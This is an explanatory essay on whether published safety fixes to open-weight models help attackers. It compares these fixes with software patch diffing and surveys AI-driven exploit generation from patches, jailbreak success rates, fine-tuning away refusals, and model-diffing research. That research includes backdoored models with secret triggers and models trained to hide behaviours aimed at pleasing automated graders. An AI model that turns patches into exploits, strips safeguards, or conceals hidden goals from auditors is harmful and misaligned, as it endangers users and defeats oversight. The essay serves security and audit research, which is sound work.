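# Do published safety fixes to open-weight models teach attackers how to undo them?

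## Open weights, safety training and what a fix consists of

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers usually train such models to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes the developer or another company later publishes a safer version of a model that is already available.

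When software makers release a security patch, attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw (a practice called patch diffing), then attack users who have not updated. Whether safety fixes to open-weight models carry a similar risk depends on what a fix consists of and who can choose not to use it.

Open-weight models are no longer weak. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. The gap was shorter in at least one dangerous skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own about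 five months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic published these findings and has an interest in the comparison because it sells competing closed models, but a US government testing centre had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 is an obvious candidate for a safety fix, though the version already released can't be recalled.

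### What training puts into the weights

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes in some detail how the company made two open-weight models. The larger has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller has 20.9 billion weights and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

To produce an answer, the software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. It then uses the weights in a long series of calculations to give each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculations again. It generates refusals in the same way as any other answer.

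Training sets the weights in stages. In the first stage, OpenAI ran trillions of tokens of text through the model and repeatedly adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This took 2.1 million hours of processor time for the larger model. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to chat or to refuse requests. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

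Turning a pretrained model into a chat model takes fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*). For gpt-oss, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields, and taught the models to use tools such as a web browser.

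Safety training is also fine-tuning, and it teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of content, such as advice on breaking the law, and to resist jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, and can be an elaborate role-play or a string of text that looks like nonsense. Developers write their own jailbreaks and train the model to resist them, but this gives only partial protection. In developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, which Bengio and colleagues collected, attackers who could try ten times with specially crafted inputs still succeeded about half the time.

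Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so the file has no separate safety component that a user could inspect or a developer could replace. A model can learn to refuse without losing what it knows, and developers train models to resist misuse even when the models hold potentially dangerous knowledge. A base model has had no such training. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) records that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models needed examples of unsafe answers to build a safety filter, and got them from base models because its safety-trained models rarely produced any.

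A developer can also keep some knowledge out of a model from the start. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially about hazardous biology, out of the first-stage training text for gpt-oss. Filtering changes a model much more deeply than training it to refuse, but it has to happen before the expensive part of training begins.

Each set of weights a developer publishes is a version of the model (researchers also say checkpoint or snapshot). If a company publishes a base model, then a chat model made from it, and six months later a safer chat model, the public has three versions and can keep all of them.

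### Who can change a model after release

With a closed model, the weights stay on the company's servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. If someone finds a serious jailbreak, the company can retrain the model, put a filter in front of it or close the accounts of the people abusing it. The change then applies to every customer, whether or not they want it.

An open-weight developer has none of these powers over copies already released. Bengio and colleagues call open release irreversible, though they consider removal from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get the weights from another host or from a copy on someone's disk. A developer can publish a better version but cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. OpenAI said that determined attackers could fine-tune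 its gpt-oss models to get round their refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections afterwards or revoke access. OpenAI offers gpt-oss neither in ChatGPT nor through its API, so every copy that people use is under someone else's control.

Many of those copies belong to deployers, the companies or people who run an open-weight model in a product or service, such as a bank with a customer-service assistant or a student with a homework app. Deployers inherit the model's flaws and have to supply the protections that a closed-model company would build around its model. They also decide whether and when to update.

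Deployers have ordinary reasons to put off updating. A new version may behave differently in ways unrelated to safety, so the deployer has to test the product again. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes major versions as typically appearing once or twice a year and costing a lot to move to, so that customers stay for long periods on models with known safety gaps. This description is there to motivate the paper's own method and is not a measurement of how long the delay lasts. The delay matters here because a fix that gave away an old weakness would do little harm to deployers' products if they all updated within the hour.

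### The forms a fix can take

A safety fix, or safety update, is a published change meant to make an already released model safer. Fixes come in several forms, which differ in what the public can download.

The plainest kind of fix is a full new version of the model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Microsoft then trained it further and published the result as MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub (2025) announced on its own model service on 17 April. The original weights are still available, so anyone can compare the two complete sets. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* description, the company used about 110,000 safety-related examples and roughly 350,000 multilingual ones on topics where people had reported bias. Microsoft wanted the new version to protect better against harm and also to answer questions that the original had blocked, so the difference between the two versions mixes training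 to refuse some things with training to stop refusing others. Microsoft also warned users that the original model's limitations, including security ones, still applied. Because a new version of this kind is a general revision that includes some safety work, it is harder to identify the safety work by comparing the weights.

A developer can instead publish a small add-on to the weights, usually called an adapter. It is a file of extra numbers that the deployer loads with the original model to alter its calculations. The file contains only the change, so nobody has to compare two versions of the model to isolate it. Adapters take little computing power to make and are easy to distribute. Each one fits only the model it was made for and leaves the original weights unchanged, so a user who does not want the change can leave the file out.

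A learned prefix is an even smaller fix. It is a block of numbers that the deployer's software places before every input to steer the model towards safer answers. The prefix that Arif and colleagues built for a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model adds 0.003% to the model's size, or about 200,000 numbers. The public receives only that block, and the model itself is unchanged.

Another kind of fix is a filter, a second model that reads what goes into the main model, or what comes out, and flags harmful material. Anyone can download Qwen3Guard, for example, in three sizes from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. It classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately labels inputs that look like jailbreaks. One variant reads whole messages, while the other checks an answer token by token as the main model writes it, so that a deployer can cut the answer off midway. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard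 technical report* describes another family of filters, which classify text against a policy that the deployer supplies. Releasing a filter gives the public a complete new model but leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so an attacker can study the filter but would learn nothing from comparing the main model's weights before and after.

The last form of fix is unlearning, which means changing or retraining a model so that it no longer holds particular data or knowledge. However well it works, the public again receives a full set of weights, as with any new version. The surest way to remove knowledge would be to filter the training text and train the model again from scratch. For a model like the larger gpt-oss, that could take roughly those 2.1 million processor hours again. Everyone who had kept a copy of the earlier version would still have a model with the knowledge in it.

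### Two attackers

A fix affects two kinds of attacker in quite different ways, so this question requires separating them, although people who worry about open-weight models tend to talk about "attackers" in general.

The private attacker downloads the model and runs it alone, perhaps to get help with malicious software, so no company sees the requests. This attacker can fine-tune the weights, leave out the filter and decline every update. If the old version is good enough for the attacker's purpose, releasing a safer one doesn't stop them. The fix could still help the attacker in two ways. If the new version is also more capable, the attacker will want it without the refusals, and having the earlier version might make those easier to remove. Comparing the two versions might also show the attacker something general about how safety training works, which would help against other models.

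The product attacker targets something a deployer has built, such as the bank's assistant. This attacker cannot access that copy's weights or any filters around it. They can only send inputs and look for a jailbreak that works, though they can practice on a downloaded copy of the same model. The product attacker is the one who resembles the attacker in the software story. If a developer publishes a fix for a certain kind of jailbreak and the bank takes four months to install it, an attacker who can learn the weakness from the fix has those four months to exploit it.

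The question is whether publishing the fix gives either attacker something that the earlier version and public research did not. The fix helps an attacker only to the extent that it lets them do more, with the same effort, than they could with the old weights and the published literature alone. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar test for open releases called marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose.

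An experiment that only strips the safety training out of a newly fixed model does not meet this standard, because the same person might have done so just as easily without seeing the old version. The experiment must also include an attempt made without the old version. It also matters which part of a release helped the attacker. Developers normally publish an explanation with a fix, and Microsoft named the public dataset that its safety examples came from. An attacker might learn more from such an explanation than from billions of changed weights, in which case a developer who wanted to reveal less would first have to limit what the explanation disclosed.

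## What software patches give away, and when that would carry over to models

Since at least 2008, security researchers have studied and measured how much a software fix reveals about the flaw it repairs. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. It becomes an n-day once somebody discloses it or the maker patches it, and attackers can still use it against any machine that hasn't installed the patch. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

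Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, that N-days (publicly known flaws) account for a large share of the harm that attackers do. This is partly because attackers can find out where to look by patch diffing, which means comparing the software before and after a fix. The changes suggest what the maker was trying to prevent, and the attacker can then build an exploit, an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Patch-diffing tools work even on compiled programs whose makers never publish the source code.

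Sometimes a patch reveals nearly everything about the flaw it fixes. A Microsoft web server of the mid-2000s was supposed to block access to certain folders, which often held passwords. It looked for the folders' names in requested web addresses, but it only handled addresses written with forward slashes. The patch added a step that turned backslashes into forward slashes, so anyone who spotted that step knew the old server had missed addresses written with backslashes.

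Most patches are harder to read than that, and turning one into an exploit used to take scarce experts weeks, which gave users time to update. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. Of 25 n-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

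### Automatic exploits in 2008

The web server patch is one of five that Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues studied in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). They wanted to know whether a computer could turn a patch into an exploit without an expert. The task is to find an input x that makes the old program P behave unsafely but not the patched program P′. If φ is a rule that labels each run of a program safe or unsafe, then φ(P(x)) must be unsafe and φ(P′(x)) must be safe.

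Many programs are vulnerable because they accept input they should reject, and programmers usually fix this by adding the missing check. An input that fails the new check is therefore likely to be an exploit for the old program. The researchers' software found the added checks, calculated inputs that would reach a check and fail it, and tried them on the old program.

The method produced an exploit for all five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The researchers knew of no published exploit for three of the five. Some exploits only crashed or froze the machine, but the one for the web server could read protected files.

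The method could handle only flaws that the maker had fixed by adding a check, so it couldn't handle a patch that made more room for long inputs instead. Brumley and colleagues still argued that defenders should assume the worst and treat anyone who has received a patch as if they already had the exploit. Microsoft distributed its patches in stages, and it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check for a new one. The first people to receive a patch could have attacked most other computers before the patch reached them.

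### What AI models have changed

Language models have since made it faster to turn patches into attacks, and have done it for many more kinds of flaw. Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models the published fixes for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, triggered 14 of the flaws and turned eight into working exploits in roughly 12 hours. It finished the first exploit in under an hour, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox would have reached users. The test used the JavaScript component alone, without the browser's other defences.

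Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, where it had only compiled programs to compare. It gained full control of the machine through eight of them, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Keeping source code private evidently no longer hides much from a strong model.

Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, but GLM-5.3 is open to anyone. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments in which the research institute Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox's fixes. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, adds fixes to its public source code before it ships them to users. It describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick. Epoch gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some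 simple tools and the information public on the day that version was released. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave it no further help, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security.

The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. GLM-5.3 did this against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work overall, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment.

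The published fixes revealed only part of the attack, and only a capable attacker could have assembled the rest. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 exploited a memory bug that Mozilla was about to fix. This let it read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the file. Every attack on the most recent versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the repair to make similar attacks harder.

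Epoch spent about $100,000 more trying the same thing on Google Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues don't take much comfort from this, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, the failure shows that access to published fixes doesn't guarantee an exploit, even with a large budget.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals have started doing this too. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers reported finding an automated system on a server its operator had left exposed. The system continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, wrote an exploit when it found a likely flaw, and launched it without waiting for a person (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real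 targets.

The same server held data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken into something, but it is less clear how much of that the automated system achieved. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that Google said some AI-generated exploits fail. Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit n-days than to hunt for new flaws, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to search.

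A smaller case from August 2026 suggests that attackers may notice a fix within minutes. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, published a proposed fix for a flaw in an OCaml web server library so that others could review it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes him saying that within about ten minutes his own website was receiving requests that tested for the same kind of flaw. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code.

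That is one person's reading of one website's logs. Scanners constantly send web servers similar requests, so some of the timing could be coincidence, and a probe doesn't show that an attack succeeded. The delay between the public fix and the repaired release is easier to establish. OCaml's *OSEC-2026-16* (2026), the project's official notice, dates the private report to 11 August, the public fix to 14 August and the repaired release to 20 August. Users were therefore exposed for six days to anyone who could read the fix, with no finished release to install.

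### How much the patch itself contributes

The Anthropic and Epoch experiments always gave the model the patch, so they show that a model can use a patch but not how well it would have done without it.

An older experiment did compare attacks with and without help, although the help was a written description of each flaw, not a patch. Fang and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-4 a set of 15 known flaws. When given the public descriptions, each a few sentences long, the agent exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) and didn't need to compare any code. Without the descriptions, it exploited one (7%). Madhavapeddy cites the result, and KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026) reports it in an account of the OCaml case.

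Stronger models appear to need less help. Before he published his fix, Madhavapeddy told his own AI agent roughly which part of the library to look at but did not describe the flaw. According to KIberblick, the agent found several related problems and built a working exploit against a local copy in under a minute. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that he could have been exploiting the flaw well before the patch was public.

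AI progress therefore affects the value of a patch to attackers in two opposite ways. A model can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, but a model good enough to do that may also find the flaw from a vague hint, or with no hint at all. According to figures in KIberblick, which Madhavapeddy attributes to the security firm VulnCheck, the average time from patch to first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to minus seven days in 2026. That means attacks now begin on average a week before the patch, and an attacker who is already using a flaw learns nothing from its fix.

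Disclosing a flaw that some attackers already know about may still teach others how to exploit it. In late August 2026, somebody was exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers, before they became public. Within a day of the disclosure, security researchers used language models to build working exploits. A campaign that the security company GreyNoise tracked four days after the disclosure went on to hit hundreds of organisations, Riley reports, and its operators probably used language models too.

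### When comparing versions pays

Patch diffing helps attackers only when most of them don't already know about the flaw, the change points to it, and other people are still running the old version. The Windows patches, for example, would have been useless to an attacker if every computer had installed them at once.

A closed model gives attackers no such opening, because the company updates every customer at once. The nonprofit FAR.AI did find hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different harmful requests, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But a jailbreak that works only on the old version of a model is useless once the company has replaced that version.

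For open-weight models, the private attacker and the product attacker need separate answers.

### The attacker who runs the model alone

Private attackers have little use for a newly revealed weakness in a model's refusals, because they can keep using the old version, and getting past its refusals was seldom the hard part. If Zhipu AI published a version of GLM-5.3 that refused to build any attacks, comparing it with the old one might reveal such weaknesses. But Epoch's researchers have already had GLM-5.3 build attacks on a browser with 200 million users, and no safeguard or refusal stopped them on Zhipu AI's own service or another company's. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say it was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. Fasano and colleagues had already got past the model's safeguards most of the time with simple techniques. Someone running the weights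 at home can also try to remove the safety training altogether.

A safety fix matters more to private attackers if the update also makes the model more capable, for example at finding software flaws. Developers may well bundle the two, since deployers have more reason to install an update that also improves their product. Private attackers have no reason to download a fix that changes only safety, except perhaps to study it.

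The change might instead reveal what the developer removed. Suppose a company retrains a model to forget part of what it knows about a family of toxins. An attacker could already have asked the old version about them, but an amateur often can't tell a correct answer from a confident-sounding mistake. The removal might suggest to them that the old answers were good enough to worry the developer. This would help the attacker only modestly, and they might learn the same thing from the developer's announcement without comparing any weights.

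### The attacker who targets a product

Suppose a bank's assistant still runs on the old version of a model. An attacker can download both the old and new versions and send them the same requests, without understanding any of the billions of weights that changed. Any request that the old version answers and the new one refuses is a hint about what the bank's assistant will still answer. Brumley and colleagues gave their software the same task, except that it looked for crashes instead of harmful answers.

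The hint helps the attacker less than it seems to, however, because the attacker has to supply the requests. Comparing two versions of a program leads an attacker to the changed code even if they didn't know what to look for, whereas with two models' answers they learn only about the requests they thought to try. An attacker with a list of promising jailbreaks can also try them directly on the old version and see which ones work, without downloading the new one.

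Software attackers can also try inputs on the unpatched program. But almost no inputs to a browser expose a flaw, so a patch that narrows the search saves attackers a great deal of work. Jailbreaks have been far easier to find. In developers' figures collected by Bengio and colleagues, attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time. When so many inputs work, an attacker learns very little from a fix that reveals one more.

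The comparison with software would become closer if models got much better at resisting jailbreaks. Suppose a model refused every harmful request unless the request included one particular string of nonsense. Nobody would be likely to guess the string, so the flaw would be rare, specific and mostly unknown, like a browser flaw, and a fix that helped an attacker find it would be very useful to them. By this reasoning, safety fixes give away more as the models they repair become safer, and developers whose models are easy to jailbreak risk the least by publishing them.

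If a developer published a fix with a note explaining that the new version resists harmful requests disguised as medical case histories, attackers would learn what to try on every product that still uses the old version. The GPT-4 agent did far better with a short description of each flaw than without one, and Madhavapeddy's agent needed only a rough direction. The developer could publish the weights without the note, at least for a while. That would protect slow deployers, but they would also know less about why they should update quickly.

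An exploit developed on a downloaded copy of Firefox has a good chance of working on a stranger's copy of the same version. But an attacker's request that works on a downloaded model may fail on a product that uses it, because the deployer may have fine-tuned the model, added instructions or put a filter in front of it. The attacker can't reproduce those changes at home, and may not know which model the product uses. Models also pick their words partly by chance, so a request that works once may fail the next time.

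The attacker also needs a reason to attack the product. Someone who wants harmful text can get it unobserved by running the old version on their own computer. Jailbreaking the bank's assistant makes sense only if it has something the download lacks, such as access to customers' accounts, the power to make payments, or computing time at the bank's expense. A student's homework app offers much less. The risk from a delayed update therefore depends heavily on what the deployer has connected the model to, and it grows as deployers turn chatbots into agents that act on people's behalf.

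### How long old versions stay in use

The strongest reason to worry about product attackers is that deployers may be slow to update. In software, the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were released a median of 19 days after they appeared in the public code, though Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to get a patch to 90% of the machines that use it, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Both are quick by industry standards, and companies commonly take weeks or months.

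Patches reach Android phones even more slowly. *N-day Vulnerabilities*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Riverside, traced security patches from Linux, which Android is built on, through the chip and phone makers that adapt it. Some patches took more than a year to reach phones. One major cause was that the maintainers of each adapted version often couldn't tell whether it contained the flaw.

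These figures don't show how long deployers keep old versions of open-weight models, and Arif and colleagues did not measure this either. The attacks in Google's report, the PaperCut campaign and the OCaml probes all involved ordinary software, so for now the argument that someone could use a model's safety fix against a deployer who has yet to install it rests on analogy.

One part of the software patch gap should be easy for model developers to avoid. Firefox and OCaml users were exposed because the maintainers worked in public, so the fix was visible before anyone could install it. A model developer can train in private and publish only the finished weights, so deployers can start using the safer version on the day attackers first see it. The developer would lose this advantage by describing the weakness in a paper two months before releasing the fix.

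Deployers of open-weight models may be more exposed after a fix is released than browser users are. Firefox downloads its own updates and needs only a restart, whereas a deployer has to install and retest a new model itself. A deployer that has fine-tuned its own variant must also repeat the fine-tuning on the new version. Until then, like the Android maintainers, it can't assume that a weakness in the developer's version is either present in or absent from its own, because its fine-tuning may have weakened the original refusals, strengthened them or left them unchanged.

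## What the difference between two model versions shows

Anyone with two versions of an open-weight model can subtract one from the other. If the developer kept the model's design, both files list their weights in the same order, and a short program can record how much each one changed. For the larger gpt-oss model, this takes 116.8 billion subtractions, which is routine for a computer, but interpreting the result is much harder.

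Suppose a model had only five weights and its developer published a safer version. These numbers are invented:

| Weight | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.412 | 0.409 | −0.003 |
| B | −1.270 | −1.270 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.055 | 0.131 | +0.076 |
| D | 0.893 | 0.887 | −0.006 |
| E | −0.318 | −0.322 | −0.004 |

Weight C moved the most, but the table doesn't show whether that made the model refuse questions about explosives, stopped it refusing questions about fireworks, or made it use more bullet points. The change in C may not even matter much, because a weight's effect depends on all the other numbers in the calculation. The small shifts in A, D and E could together affect the model more than the large one in C.

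The patch to Microsoft's old web server was far easier to read than a change in a model's weights, because any programmer who found the added step could see what it was for. Even a compiled program is made of instructions with known meanings, which individual weights don't have. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that weight changes "are not generally interpretable", and they try to find a way to interpret them.

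### Comparing what models do

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a model to learn what training changed. Researchers compare the versions' weights, answers and internal activity, and the scores they give to possible next words. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens the field to the version-control systems that programmers use to review changes in code. Anthropic used model diffing to track how training led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to recognise tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, reports that others have used it to study fine-tuning, how concepts develop during a model's initial training and the effects of adding vision.

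Much of this research is meant to help auditors check whether fine-tuning gave a model harmful behaviour that was unintended or deliberately hidden. *Watch the Weights* (2025), for instance, analyses weight differences to monitor fine-tuned models whose training data isn't available. An attacker comparing two open versions has the same files as an auditor, so the auditors' success rates are a fair guide to what an attacker could learn.

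The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to compare their answers, without examining the weights. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests from real chatbot users to both versions of a model and had another language model pick out systematic differences. With two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this method found undocumented changes of style. For example, the preview release put tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable release. The method also detected reckless financial advice from a Qwen model that researchers had trained to give it, although the harmful advice appeared on only 3.4% of the test requests.

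It missed that a Gemma model had been trained to assume the user was a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the answers. A safety fix could easily go unnoticed in the same way. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so two versions that differ only on such requests would look the same on everyday ones. An attacker would have to guess which requests to try.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

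Fine-tuned models usually answer poorly when asked what their fine-tuning changed, so Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to improve their answers. The adapter had to learn from changes whose meaning was already known. To provide these, the researchers made 4,760 variants of a model, each of which favoured a different topic, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. One variant worked basketball into its answers whenever the right code appeared and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of the variants and kept the other 100 for testing.

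With a four-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for closeness to the true topic. Answers from the variants themselves, asked directly without the adapter, averaged 1.21. The adapter did about as well with a Gemma 3 model of the same size. In a second test, each variant had trained on 100 news stories written from a single headline that it never saw. The adapter had to supply that headline, and scored 4.22 with Qwen and 4.56 with Gemma.

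These scores are high, but each adapter was good only at the specific task it had learned. When the adapter trained to name topics was tested on headlines, or the reverse, scores fell to between 1.08 and 1.25, about the same as asking without an adapter. Nearly all the model changes these adapters learned from were also small, and themselves took the form of adapters. When Goel and colleagues changed all of a model's weights instead, the method still worked well on Gemma but noticeably less well on Qwen.

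In the most relevant failure, Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models. Guessing would produce the same result, since the codes had three digits. The researchers suspect that it is harder to work backwards from a behaviour to the input that triggers it, which is what an attacker looking for a jailbreak would want to do.

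Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later made the method much more general in *Introspection Adapters*, using a more varied set of planted behaviours and larger models, mainly a Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have hidden bad habits, such as excessive deference to the user, and were trained not to admit to them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Another model had 52 planted behaviours that all served one hidden aim, to please the automated graders used in training. The adapter revealed 16 of the behaviours but never the aim.

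Shenoy and colleagues also made nine models that complied with harmful requests written in cipher but behaved normally when they were in plain text. For seven of the nine, the method revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but its output never mentioned a cipher. The researchers find this unsurprising because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, and the models had learned only to write the replies.

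Training against a jailbreak commonly has the same layout, with the jailbreak in the user's message and a refusal in the reply. If the explanation is right, these tools would be better at detecting an increase in refusals than at identifying which jailbreak the developer was worried about. This is an inference from how the training works, and neither study tested it on a safety fix.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, come closer to reading a real change in safety. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published on Hugging Face, often for purposes unrelated to safety. They ran 1,523 safety tests on each fine-tuned model and on the model it came from, and another AI model graded every answer from 1 to 5 for how far it went along with a harmful request. The change in the average grade showed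 whether fine-tuning had made the model safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or cybercrime. They then trained an adapter to report these shifts, and what it learned carried over to models and categories that were not in its training data.

An attacker would gain little from this, because learning that a new version is safer on cybercrime doesn't give them a jailbreak that works on the old one. Yoshida and colleagues also got the correct answers for their adapter by sending the same requests to both versions, which an attacker could do without an adapter.

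### Traces of narrow training

A model calculates many intermediate numbers, called its internal activity, between reading some text and choosing the next token. This activity varies with the text, while the weights stay the same. Researchers have tools that translate the activity roughly into words.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed the same random, unrelated web text to models from before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in their internal activity. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". The researchers also exaggerated the difference while a model was writing. When they did this to a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began describing a cosy cat coffee.

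An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 received these results and had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven originals with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on bad advice, six to play a word-guessing game and one to express a love of cats. The agent identified the broad aim for 91% of the models when it could also ask them five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents had more trouble with the details. The first earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

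Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes helps the model predict them, and the bias persists when the text is about something else. When they removed the bias, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

If the traces appear because the fine-tuning documents are so alike, mixing in more varied text should hide them, and it mostly did. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the mixing also made a small Llama model learn its false facts less well.

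Chat training, which uses varied examples, left little or no trace. It also didn't hide a later, narrow stage of training. The researchers compared some of the finished models with the original base models, so the difference included both the chat training and the false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before.

Diluting the training data now hides less than it did in that study. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, including Minder and Dumas, 2026) compares the scores that each version uses to calculate how likely each token is to come next. Fine-tuning might raise the word "cake" from extremely unlikely to just unlikely, a change that would almost never show in an answer but does show in the scores. The method runs both versions over ordinary text and lists the tokens that most often have the largest score increases. It doesn't need access to the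 models' internal activity, but both versions must divide text into the same tokens, as successive versions of one model normally do.

Diff Mining found more relevant words than the earlier method at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document, and an AI agent given its word lists also did better. Kocher and colleagues also tried it on the 70-billion-weight Llama with 52 planted behaviours, each of which came from a false belief about what automated graders reward, such as chocolate in every recipe. The list of raised tokens included "chocolate", "atomic" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), and matched at least a third of the 52 beliefs, even though the model had been trained to hide them.

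That result overstates what an outsider would learn, because the researchers matched the tokens against a list of the beliefs. Someone without the list would see "chocolate" and have to guess whether the model recommended it, refused to discuss it or had simply been trained on many recipes. The choice of text also mattered, as the researchers found a belief about colour words in Spanish answers when they used Spanish or multilingual text. They acknowledge that their range of tests was limited and that they relied on AI graders, as Minder and colleagues did.

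A fix that taught a model to refuse would presumably make the opening words of a refusal more likely, and those words are much the same whatever the request. None of these experiments shows whether the difference between the two versions would also reveal the subject of the refused requests.

### Whether safety has a place of its own

A safety fix would be easier to find by comparing two model versions if safety training changed a distinct part of the model. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

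Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons responsible for a model's safe behavior. A neuron here is an intermediate number calculated at a fixed place in the model. They took Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about seven billion weights each, trained them to chat and then gave them safety training. They ranked the neurons by how much their activity differed between the chat version and the safety-trained version. Then, as the chat version wrote answers, they replaced the activity of its 20,000 top-ranked neurons with that of the same neurons in the safety-trained version.

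Those 20,000 neurons made up 2.9% to 5.7% of the neurons in each model. Copying them recovered about 90% of the safety-trained version's performance on safety tests, while copying the same number of random neurons did nothing. When the researchers repeated the training five times with different random choices, they found nearly the same neurons each time.

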